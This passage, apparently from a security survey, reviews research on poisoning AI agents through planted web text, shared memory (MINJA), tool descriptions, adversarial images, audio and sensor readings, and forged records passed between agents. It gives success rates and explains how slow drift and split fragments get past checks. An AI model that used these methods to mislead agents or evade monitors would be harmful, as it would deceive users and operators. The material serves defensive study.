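Planted text affected the agents' reports even when it was diluted in a longer page. When the agents read full Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, those words made up less than 4% of the retrieved text, but the invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports. The planted text was also hard to recognise because it was more fluent than typical Reddit comments, so a filter that discards odd-sounding text would have kept it while removing genuine comments.

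These rates apply only if the planted words stay on the page long enough for a search engine to index them. The experiment did not test whether moderators would delete them first. But moderators can also miss false text, and Zhang and colleagues describe an editor of Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of invented articles on Russian history went unnoticed for over a decade.

The researchers did not attack commercial products, because that would have required publishing the false text. Instead, they compared the products' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's, so exposure to this kind of attack probably differs a good deal between products.

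### From one bad reading to a lasting record

A planted page can affect only the tasks in which an agent reads it, unless the agent saves a false claim from the page to its memory. The claim can then affect later, unrelated tasks, even after someone has corrected the page.

Suppose a delivery note in the warehouse falsely states that the carrier's new temperature loggers read three degrees too high. The text agent summarises the note and saves the claim to the shared memory. The goods are cold that day, so nothing goes wrong. Three weeks later, the same carrier delivers a pallet at 10 °C. The coordinator retrieves the saved claim, subtracts three degrees from the reading and releases the pallet. It then records that another delivery from this carrier passed.

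*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into writing, retrieval and use. The success rate for one later task therefore has an extra factor:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the chance of harm in any one later task is 10%, half of what it would be without the writing step. But the record stays in memory. If ten relevant tasks follow and their outcomes are independent once the record is written, the chance that at least one causes harm is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%. A test of a single later task would miss most of this risk.

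The software that writes an agent's memories often summarises or rewrites the planted words, so a search for the original wording may find nothing. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, distinguishes persistence, in which the agent later retrieves the original entry, from propagation, in which it writes new entries containing the poison or changes clean entries to include it. The coordinator propagated the poison when it recorded a passed delivery. Deleting the note about the loggers would leave that record in place, and the carrier would still have an undeserved good history.

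*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that attacks succeed more often on agents that read and write memory more aggressively, and that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against them. One reason is that agents retrieve long-term memories without checking where they came from, so an agent can retrieve a stranger's sentence weeks later and treat it as its own note.

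### MINJA and its test on health records

An attacker may be able to poison an agent's memory just by asking it questions. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory all users share. The user asks questions that lead the agent to write a false link into its reasoning, for example that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent saves the question and its reasoning as an example. Over several rounds, the user makes the questions look more ordinary, so that the agent will retrieve the saved examples when somebody else asks about that patient.

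Dong and colleagues used benchmark data to test health-record, shopping and question-answering agents that ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the false reasoning, a rate they call injection success. Afterwards, an average of 76.8% of other users' questions about the victim (a patient, drug, product or term) also led to the false reasoning. This second rate was 90.0% on the eICU hospital database, where the attack swapped medications, and 57.0% on MIMIC-III, where it swapped patients.

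The health-record agent started with only four genuine records in memory, and the other agents had none. In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tried the attack on a health-record agent with a few more genuine records (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*). They added six, two of them about the victim, and varied how many records the agent retrieved for each question.

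| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The percentages are attack success rates. The last two rows used four attack queries instead of two, a change that made no significant difference by itself. When the memory holds six genuine records and four planted ones, an agent that retrieves ten records retrieves all of them. GPT-4o-mini therefore had all four planted records in its prompt, but the attack succeeded in only 38% of trials, probably because the genuine records showed it how to answer correctly.

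A large store of records protects against poisoning only if enough of them resemble the question about the victim. PoisonedRAG succeeded against 2.7 million passages because so few were close to the target question, and a newly admitted patient may have no earlier records at all. Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to poison, but this doesn't follow from their experiment. It used one pair of patients and one question, and it ranked records by how few character changes would turn one text into the other, which favours genuine records about the same patient.

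The original experiments support the same conclusion. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of unrelated queries from 25 to 100, the success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. They attribute this to the short and similar questions in that dataset, which make the planted records harder to retrieve. On eICU, the rate fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for the shopping agent it hardly changed. Genuine records can therefore protect an agent well or hardly at all, and an operator would have to measure the effect on the system's own data.

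### Attacks that unfold over many steps

Memory poisoning can do harm even when each of an agent's steps passes a check. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a University of Calgary researcher describes research with Hadis Karimipour on 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each the series of steps an agent takes during an attack. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Evaluations of individual steps could miss the backdoor and slow-drift attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions.

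In the warehouse, slow drift could get past a check that compares each note only with the previous one. Suppose ten notes in the shared memory each raise the temperature that staff supposedly tolerate by 0.3 °C, taking the limit from 8 to 11 °C. A check that allows a difference of 0.5 °C between notes would pass all ten. A check against the manufacturer's sheet with the same allowance would stop the second note, which is already 0.6 °C too high.

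An attacker can also split a false claim across several records. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites work by Lin and colleagues in which each fragment is harmless by itself, so a filter that checks one record at a time doesn't reject any of them. The fragments cause harm only when the agent retrieves them together.

Examining the whole trajectory helps, but it can also flag harmless runs. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a simple rule for detecting attacks that use memory to make an agent send data out. The rule flags any run in which the agent looks something up in memory and then sends a message. It initially scored 0.96 at separating attacks from normal runs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in a follow-up covering 13 models and 4,160 runs, it wrongly flagged between 25% and 58% of harmless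 runs among models that routinely consult memory before acting, because these models also look things up before sending legitimate messages.

### Tool descriptions and tool outputs

Agents also rely on the descriptions that come with their tools, which explain what each tool does and what inputs it takes. Software commonly puts the descriptions of all available tools in the prompt so that the model can choose between them. A false description can therefore influence a task even if the agent never calls that tool. If the description of a new lookup tool in the warehouse claimed that all temperature readings are already corrected, the sensor agent might skip a correction it still needs to make. The supplier can also change the description after the warehouse has approved the tool.

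Tool outputs are the replies that tools return to an agent. A malicious tool can return false values, but a tool that works correctly can also return poisoned content. An email tool, for example, returns whatever people have sent. The agent often has no second source to check the output against. Where tools call code from a shared library, one corrupted function can affect every agent that uses it. In 2025, Long and Li published an attack of this kind, called FuncPoison, on a multi-agent driving system.

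Poisoned tool output can also stay in an agent's memory after the tool is removed. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) lists tool output among the indirect routes into memory, in which an agent processes malicious outside data and stores the result as trusted.

### What people have seen in use

Researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. (The article also attributes the MINJA results to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which are the models from the January 2026 study.) The article describes a hypothetical scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which a page about travel disruption contains text, invisible to human readers, that names a certain firm as the official emergency booking service. The assistant saves this as a fact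 and recommends the firm a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled. The attack would need no stolen password or malware.

Some people already try this for commercial gain. Microsoft reported in 2026 that companies were planting recommendations for themselves in assistants' memories. After Zhang and colleagues released an early version of their paper, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements told the researchers that they too were seeing posts meant to influence AI answers, and the moderators changed their rules.

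Zhang and colleagues then simulated the supplement case with 460 questions based on real posts. They altered one page to recommend a nonexistent compound. Co-STORM retrieved the altered text for 99 questions and named the compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the total. The rate is lower than in most of their other tests because the questions were more varied and the search returned the page less often. It is still worrying because regulators have not approved most of these substances.

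In November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that security researchers were still the main people demonstrating memory poisoning, and that attackers were not yet using it broadly. He expects attackers to adopt it to stay inside systems quietly, because a poisoned memory needs no running program that a scanner could find.

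Both accounts can be right. A company that wants an assistant to recommend it gains from influencing many users slightly and risks little if the attempt fails, whereas a thief who wants one particular payment needs the agent to retrieve the right record at the right moment. Promotion would then spread before theft or sabotage. It may also be harder to count, since users have little reason to report a planted recommendation.

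## Corrupted images, audio and sensor readings

An attacker can also mislead an agent by changing what its camera, microphone or sensors pick up, without altering any document or memory. Other agents usually receive only a written description of the signal, so a false reading tends to reach them as an ordinary sentence.

### From a signal to a sentence

A vision-language model represents images, like text, as lists of numbers. An encoder typically cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a list called a vision token. The model then processes the vision tokens together with the text tokens.

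*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways sound can enter a model. Older systems transcribe speech and pass only the words to a language model, losing much of the acoustic information. Newer models take in audio directly. Some convert short stretches of sound into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Others use continuous features, which keep more acoustic detail, and a few combine the two.

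None of these steps tests whether the signal is genuine. A photograph of an intact seal produces the same vision tokens whether someone took it today or last week.

Converting sensor readings into a written description can also remove the evidence of tampering. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) simulated a wheeled robot whose laser scanner measures distances in 360 directions. Software grouped the readings into eight sectors, kept the shortest distance in each, and described in writing which sectors were clear and which had something close. A language model used this description to steer the robot.

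Dorzhiev replaced the real scans with three kinds of false scan and ran each 30 times. Every time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the movement the attacker wanted. In one case, it stopped the robot because seven sectors were close, although the way ahead was clear.

A model that relies on its description should usually turn or stop when the description contains an obstacle, so the 100% figure mainly measures the lack of any check on the scan. The model could hardly have made that check itself. In one false scan, all 360 readings were exactly 0.3 metres, which a scanner in a real room would be very unlikely to produce, but the model received only eight sectors marked as close.

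The attack required access to the robot's internal messages, which had no authentication by default. An attacker with that access could also have sent movement commands directly, but a monitor might have detected a strange command. The commands resulting from this attack, and the logs, were consistent with the reported surroundings.

The warehouse's sensor agent also reduces a whole journey to one number, a highest reading of 6.4 °C. The full record might show exactly 6.4 °C for ten hours, which would suggest a stuck or tampered logger, but the maximum alone looks normal. The report has no margin of error either, and if the logger can be wrong by two degrees, the goods may have been warmer than the permitted 8 °C. Without knowing where the number came from, the coordinator can't consider that the carrier had the logger for the entire journey.

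Agents may rely too much on a description even when they still have the image. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Multi-Agent System*, studied this with ordinary errors and no attacker. They measured attention, the weighting a model uses to combine its inputs, in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a small open model. Average attention on vision tokens fell 62%, from 0.165 at the start to 0.063 by the twentieth agent turn. It may have fallen partly because attention weights add up to one and each turn can add more text. Yu and colleagues argue that later agents treat earlier descriptions as strong evidence and so amplify mistakes in them.

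Their remedy passes selected vision tokens from agent to agent along with the text. In a chain of LLaVA-v1.5-7B agents, it improved results on eight benchmarks by an average of 3.5%. This may prevent some errors in describing images, but it wouldn't help with an altered photograph, because the vision tokens would contain the alteration too.

### Printed words in front of a camera

The easiest way to corrupt an image is to add words to it, which requires no knowledge of the model. Many vision-language models use an encoder trained like CLIP. According to *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), irrelevant text in a picture shifts the encoder's output towards the meaning of the words and away from what the picture shows. The paper traces the problem to particular components of the encoder and finds that adjusting them makes models more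 robust without retraining.

*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, on which 99 vision-language models lost an average of 26% in accuracy when images contained misleading text. Text added with software had much the same effect as handwritten notes, so tests on edited images are probably a reasonable guide to the effect of a physical sticker.

*QuISE* (2026) describes how a model can treat text in an image as evidence or as an instruction. In the warehouse, a label that describes the broken seal beside it as intact would be false evidence. A label with an instruction for the image agent to approve the pallet would be an indirect prompt injection. The image agent can't avoid the problem by ignoring all printed text, because it has to read the lot number.

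### False remarks and hidden changes in audio

A spoken remark in a recording can work like a printed label. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) added a synthetic voice to recordings of everyday sounds and music. The voice mentioned a sound that was not there, such as a barking dog. They then asked models either to describe everything in the recording or to answer a question that assumed the sound was there, such as when the dog barked.

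The table gives the share of answers that treated an absent sound as real, counting only sounds that would have been plausible in the scene. GPT-5.2 judged the answers and agreed with human judges on 92.4% of a sample of 200.

| Model | Asked to describe the recording | Asked a question that assumed the sound |
|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | 10.5% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 47.9% | 95.7% |
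| Audio Flamingo 3 | 58.2% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 94.6% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4 Audio | 96.3% | 95.9% |

The wording of the question made a big difference for four of the six models. This matters in a multi-agent system because the question often comes from an orchestrator, which may have read the same false claim elsewhere. An orchestrator that asks when the alarm went off is more likely to get a false confirmation than one that asks what the recording contains.

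Seth and colleagues tried two remedies on Qwen2.5-Omni. Asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference to either rate. Fine-tuning it on examples of correct and incorrect answers reduced the rate from 94.6% to 67.8% for descriptions, but only from 96.7% to 86.6% for questions that assumed the sound.

The changes in an adversarial example may be harder for people to notice than a label or a voice. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes to an image or sound recording make the intended output more likely.

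Chen and colleagues shaped such changes to resemble the natural echo of a room. They assumed that the attacker can alter a recording that someone gives to the model, but cannot see or change that person's instructions. The altered recording works as an indirect prompt injection. In tests on 13 open models, using user instructions that the attacker had not seen, average success rates across six kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79% to 96%.

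Two models resisted the attack better than the rest in some tests. The attack triggered the intended misbehaviour in SpeechGPT only 15% to 42% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, which gives the attacker fewer options than the more than 16,300 in two other token-based models. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending an email, so an attack meant to email out the user's calendar worked only 59% of the time.

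Needing the model's weights limits attackers less than it seems, because companies often publish models closely related to their commercial ones. Chen and colleagues also got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to take unauthorised actions. The method seems to work for other purposes too. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used subtle audio changes to make five models produce harmful content, with average success rates of 60% to 78%.

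### Combining two sensors

A second sensor can expose a false reading from the first, but it may also fail to. When several sensors measure the same quantity, software often fuses their readings with a precision-weighted mean, which gives more weight to the more accurate ones:

x̂ = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

x₁ and x₂ are the two readings, x̂ is the combined estimate, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the error variances, the average squared errors of the sensors. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, no other weighted mean of the readings is more accurate. The method therefore works well for ordinary noise, but an attacker's offset does not average out to zero.

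Suppose a robotic forklift uses two sensors to measure its distance from a wall. Their error variances are 1 and 4 square metres, so their weights are:

w₁ = (1/1) ÷ (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

w₂ = (1/4) ÷ (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.2

The wall is 20 metres away, and an attacker adds 5 metres to the better sensor's reading. Leaving ordinary noise aside, the sensors now read 25 and 20 metres:

x̂ = 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 20 = 24 metres

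The estimate is wrong by 4 metres, far more than the uncertainty the software calculates for it. The combined variance is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 square metres, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres, so the true distance is about 4.5 standard deviations from the estimate.

A common safeguard rejects readings that disagree by more than three standard deviations. The variances of independent errors add, so the difference between these sensors has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4), or about 2.24 metres. The 5-metre disagreement is about 2.2 standard deviations, so it passes the check. Ordinary noise would push about 22% of the altered readings over the threshold.

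Checking over time would be more effective. If the noise is independent from one moment to the next, the average of two successive differences has a standard deviation of about 1.6 metres. A constant 5-metre offset is then about 3.2 standard deviations and fails the check.

The size of the disagreement also doesn't indicate how much damage the attacker has done. The same offset in the less accurate sensor would produce the same disagreement but move the estimate by only 1 metre.

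A third sensor helps if it is accurate enough and the attacker can't alter it by the same route. Suppose the third sensor also has a variance of 1 and reads 20 metres. Adding it to the weighted mean only reduces the error from 4 metres to 2.2. But the third sensor differs from the altered one by 5 ÷ √2, or about 3.5 standard deviations, and agrees with the unaltered one, so the software can identify which reading to exclude. If the third sensor had a variance of 4, the disagreement would be 2.2 standard deviations again, and the altered reading would still pass.

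Taking the median of the three readings, 20 metres, would work in both cases. But if two of the sensors send their data through the same compromised device, the median will be the false value, and the software may exclude the only correct reading.

Agents that exchange sentences often can't do these calculations. A report that the wall is 25 metres away doesn't include a variance, and the coordinator can't tell whether two agents used the same sensor. If the coordinator counted the altered reading twice, as if it came from two independent sensors, the error would grow from 4 metres to 4.4.

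### Poisoned telemetry

Telemetry is data that machines automatically send about their own state or surroundings. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested what happens when language models explain poisoned telemetry to a human operator. In a simulation using real data on German electricity demand, an agent adjusted power generation to match demand. It combined each new reading with its previous expectation, much as the forklift combines readings from two sensors.

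The researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand reading for ten hourly steps. The agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of grid capacity. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini each wrote a one-sentence explanation of the agent's action at every step. None of the 30 explanations mentioned a problem, and one by GPT-4o described the response to the false reading as routine.

This is fairly weak evidence that language models can't spot poisoned telemetry. All 30 explanations concern a single attack, and the models had instructions to focus on practical implications and leave out the maths. The offset was only about 1.5 times the agent's usual forecast error of 403 megawatts. A simple statistical check might have missed it too, but Raval and colleagues did not test one. They suggest giving the explaining model a second, independent estimate of demand, but they haven't tested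 that either.

Outsiders can sometimes write into telemetry without access to any sensor, because cloud services log requests and the sender chooses parts of each request, such as file names. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which crafted requests planted misleading telemetry that led IT-operations agents to compromise their own computer clusters. Software that cleaned the telemetry according to its structure blocked the attacks without affecting normal performance. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) similarly recommends separating what the cloud provider generates in a log from what a client supplies, and marking the client's parts as data for the model.

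False telemetry can also distort statistics. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked. An attacker reports failures for secure libraries and successes for a malicious one, so the agent starts recommending the malicious library to other users. Defenders could look for a single source that accounts for most of the reports, such as 90% of the failures.

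The effects on larger systems are more speculative. Gaba, Motwani and colleagues (2026) outline in *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems* how tampered telemetry could corrupt a digital twin (a software model of a mobile network's current state) and then the decisions agents make with it. They describe the full chain of effects as an extrapolation from experiments in related fields.

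### HAM3

Most of the image and sound experiments above tested one model at a time. Zhou, Wu and colleagues used a set of attacks called HAM3 against a complete system of agents that answers questions about images. They presented the work in *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning* at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference.

The system had a master agent that planned and coordinated the work, and six sub-agents that handled image understanding, human attributes, object detection, image conversion, image segmentation and coding. The sub-agents had 13 tools between them, and the system had both shared and individual memories.

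Zhou and colleagues used 5,984 image-question pairs from GQA, a dataset with questions that need several steps of reasoning. They tested five models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Qwen-7B), Qwen2.5-VL-32B, GLM-4V-Plus, o1-mini and GPT-4o. They also tested three reasoning schemes. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Plan-and-Solve makes a plan before carrying it out, and Reflexion has agents review their earlier attempts. All the attacks took place at run time. The success rates count only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, about 60% of the total.

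HAM3 divides the attacks into three layers. Perception attacks change the image, the question or both. Communication attacks add fake agents, plant false memories or shared instructions, or make agents wait for one another indefinitely. Reasoning attacks insert false steps into an agent's reasoning, and the results for this layer also include fake tools and altered roles.

In one joint image-text attack, the original question was which animal a woman was riding, and the correct answer was an elephant. The attacked question was what colour her horse was, and the system answered brown. As in the audio experiments, the question already contained the false claim, here that she was riding a horse. An attacker who can change only the photograph would have less influence.

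Under ReAct, the joint attack succeeded in 60.8% of eligible trials with Qwen-7B and 43.2% with GPT-4o. Changing the image alone was almost as effective, at 57.7% and 41.8%. The gap for Qwen-7B is 2.3 points in the paper's text but 3.1 in its table. The joint attack was the strongest perception attack in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and scheme.

A check on whether the image and question match might not have caught the joint attack, because the attack made them match slightly better. Their CLIP similarity averaged 20.4% for the jointly attacked pairs and 15.8% for the clean ones.

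The next table compares the strongest attack at each layer for the smallest Qwen model and GPT-4o:

| Scheme and model | Perception | Communication | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen-7B | 60.8% (joint) | 65.0% (blocking) | 78.3% (false steps) |
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 43.2% (joint) | 49.0% (blocking) | 65.0% (false steps) |
| Plan-and-Solve, Qwen-7B | 59.8% (joint) | 71.8% (blocking) | 69.5% (fake tools) |
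| Plan-and-Solve, GPT-4o | 38.7% (joint) | 41.8% (false memories) | 48.7% (false steps) |
| Reflexion, Qwen-7B | 51.2% (joint) | 56.7% (blocking) | 62.2% (fake tools) |
| Reflexion, GPT-4o | 43.0% (image only) | 43.0% (fake agents) | 52.2% (false steps) |

Zhou and colleagues write that reasoning attacks had the highest success rate in every setting, but their table has two exceptions. Under Plan-and-Solve, blocking was the most effective attack on both Qwen models. Its success rate with Qwen-7B was 71.8%, which was 9.3 points higher than the rate for false memories and 15.6 points higher than the rate for false shared instructions. The text again differs from the table, giving these gaps as about 15 and 28 points. Blocking is also a different kind of harm, because staff will probably notice sooner when a system stops responding than when it gives plausible wrong answers.

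An attacker needs access inside the system to rewrite an agent's reasoning or replace its tools, whereas an outsider may be able to alter a photograph, so reasoning attacks aren't necessarily the greater risk in practice despite their higher rates. The layers also differ less when the results are averaged over all the attacks and models. The ReAct system solved 59.0% of all tasks without an attack, 29.5% under perception attacks, 27.6% under communication attacks and 23.6% under reasoning attacks.

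All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models. Every attack succeeded less often against GPT-4o than against Qwen-7B, which suggests that stronger models are less vulnerable. Most of the attacks still succeeded against GPT-4o more than a third of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also examined whether failures were limited to one agent. In 58.8% of the perception-layer failures, several agents produced the same wrong output or wrong outputs that were consistent with each other. The share was 49.8% for communication attacks and 58.4% for reasoning attacks. Such errors are dangerous because a coordinator could easily mistake agreement between its sub-agents for confirmation.

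But consistent errors don't establish that one agent misled another. The agents worked on the same altered image and question, apparently with the same underlying model, so they could have made the same mistake separately. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to give false information to only one agent and trace it through the messages to the others.

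## How a false claim passes from one agent to the next

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) gave false information to only one agent, which the HAM3 experiments had not done. They hid forged records in a store of files and compared what happened when a strong model read the files itself with what happened when it sent a weaker model to read them.

### One handover, step by step

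In the warehouse, the retrieval store might contain two sheets for the same vaccine. The genuine sheet gives a range of 2 to 8 °C. An attacker has added a second sheet, presented as a correction, that gives 2 to 15 °C. The forged sheet has no document number and is dated earlier than the genuine one.

A pallet arrives at 9 °C, and the coordinator asks the text agent for the permitted range. The text agent finds both the genuine sheet and the forged one. It has enough information to detect the forgery, but it uses the forged sheet and replies that the range is 2 to 15 °C. Because 9 °C is within that range, the coordinator has the pallet released. The text agent never reports that it found two sheets or that one of them looked odd.

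An agent that was nearly undecided can also send exactly the same message as one that was certain, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. In their tests, every model was less overconfident when it received an uncertainty signal along with another model's output. But the coordinator can't use a single score to distinguish a conflict between documents from a badly scanned page, so it can't determine what to check. Shi and colleagues prefer to pass on part of the first model's internal state, which contains more information but is harder for people to interpret.

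Writing the doubt down is not always enough. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a requirement can still appear in a handover but no longer stop the next agent from acting.

The format of a message also affects whether an agent accepts a false claim. Orchestrators often call a sub-agent in the same way as a tool, so its answer comes back as a tool result, just as a search result or a temperature reading would. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that the system then accepts a model's opinion as an observation, although nobody has observed anything new. Wang and Mannby have some evidence for this. Models adopted a fabricated report in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it came as a sub-agent's tool result, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when the same words came as a message from another agent.

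A filter for hostile instructions would miss the forged sheet, because the sheet gives a false storage rule but no command. A filter that checks only outside material would also miss the text agent's reply, because the reply comes from inside the system. Wang and Mannby also tried a forgery that openly gave instructions to automated readers, and the models resisted it in every setting tested. Broader filters may not do much better. Zhang and colleagues tried simple anomaly detection on the text that their research agents read and on the finished reports, and neither check reliably found the planted recommendations.

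### Forged records in Claude Code and Codex

Wang and Mannby wrote 180 short fictional passages and paired each with a question that had two possible answers, such as which of two people designed a treaty. Because the passages were fictional, the models could not have learned the answers in training. The genuine record always stayed in the store, so a careful reader could still find the right answer.

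The forgeries came in several kinds. Most could be recognized because they were older than the record they supposedly corrected and lacked the catalogue line found in every genuine record.

- "Correction" is a notice that someone has amended the earlier record.
- "Gloss" is a signed note in which a senior archivist claims that people have misread the record.
- "Volume" is several later sources that repeat the false answer.
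- "Stacked" combines all three, as five documents in a store of 35 files.
- "Clean correction" is the correction notice without the telltale signs.

The researchers ran two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, without changing the agents' code or built-in prompts. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 was the orchestrator and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 was the sub-agent. In Codex, the models were GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra. The researchers also wrote a third system, a 200-line program, and ran it with other models. This was run-time poisoning of real products, but in a sandbox with invented files.

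They also forced the orchestrators to delegate. In Claude Code they removed the orchestrator's file tools, and in Codex they told the orchestrator to delegate and checked each trial. In ordinary use, either orchestrator could have opened the files itself.

The table shows the number of facts, out of 180 unless stated, for which the system answered correctly without the forgery but chose the attacker's answer with it. A dash marks a combination that Wang and Mannby did not run.

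| System | Forgery | Orchestrator reads | Weaker model reads alone | Orchestrator delegates to weaker model | Orchestrator delegates to equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Gloss | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code | Clean correction | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex | Gloss | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
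| Codex | Stacked | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex | Volume | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Codex | Correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | Clean correction | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Own program | Stacked | 27 | – | 149 | – |
| Own program | Volume | 0 of 540 | – | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

Delegation raised errors most clearly with the stacked forgery in Claude Code, from 1 to 75, and with the gloss in Codex, from 0 to 44.

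The errors nearly disappeared when the sub-agent was the same model as the orchestrator, as the last column shows. When the researchers repeated the delegation with no forged files in the store, neither product made an error in 180 trials. Delegation therefore increased errors only when the store contained forged files and the sub-agent read them less carefully than the orchestrator did.

The conditions still differed in how the task was worded. An orchestrator that read the files itself had to choose between two names, while a sub-agent worked from the orchestrator's brief, which usually asked for a summary. Wang and Mannby could give both the same wording only in their own program. But in Claude Code and Codex, sub-agents as strong as the orchestrator also worked from such briefs and hardly ever erred, so the wording is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors.

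The effect also appeared with other kinds of documents. In an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, orchestrators that read the stacked forgery themselves made no errors in 59 trials, while those that delegated the reading made 32 errors in 60 trials. The attack did not work in a code repository, perhaps because the models could check a claim there with one search.

### What the reports left out

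Claude Code lets researchers read what the sub-agent sent back to the orchestrator. When the orchestrator opened the stacked forgery itself, it noted the missing provenance in all 180 trials, whereas the Haiku sub-agent reported it in only 96.

When the report included the warning, the orchestrator still adopted the false answer in 21 of 96 trials (22%). When the report left it out, the orchestrator did so in 54 of 84 (64%). The missing warning probably accounts for much of the harm, but not all of it. The gloss results complicate this explanation. Only 55 reports kept the provenance there, yet the error rates were 7% with it and 13% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sub-agent also chose which reports included the warning, so those trials may have differed in other ways.

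Another possible cause is that an orchestrator checks less once it has delegated. With the stacked forgery, it averaged 6.3 tool-using turns when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby treat this as a hypothesis. They have not run the experiment that would test it, in which the orchestrator still delegates but is either forced or forbidden to look at the original record once.

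Handovers lose information even when nobody is attacking. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested six models on 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. The study compared a single agent that played eight rounds and kept its full history with a chain of eight agents that played one round each, leaving the next a note of up to 300 characters. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the models gained from having the full history.

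Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Changing agents did not cause it, because a chain in which every agent received the complete record did as well as the single agent. When each writer could consult the record of all earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Telling the writers to record their evidence, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, changed little.

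Something similar probably applies to forgeries. The text agent could have caught the forged sheet by comparing two documents, but an agent that receives only the text agent's summary can't make that comparison. Telling every agent to mention its doubts won't help if the agent that read the documents didn't have any.

### Aggregators with and without the source

In a separate simulation, Wang and Mannby measured the pass-through rate, the share of cases in which an agent repeats an error it received from another agent. An attacking agent argued with a worker agent, which then reported its conclusion to an aggregator. The aggregator saw neither the argument nor the source.

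Five models served as aggregators: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With honest workers, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials. The attacker then fooled the workers in 757 of 780 trials, and the aggregators repeated the error in 751 of those, a pass-through rate of 99.2%. The rate was at least 98% for each of the five models.

This is little evidence about the aggregators' judgement, because each had one report, two possible answers and nothing to check the report against, much like the simulated robot that followed every false scan. When the researchers also gave the aggregators the source, leaving the workers just as corrupted, this reduced the errors to 0 in 780.

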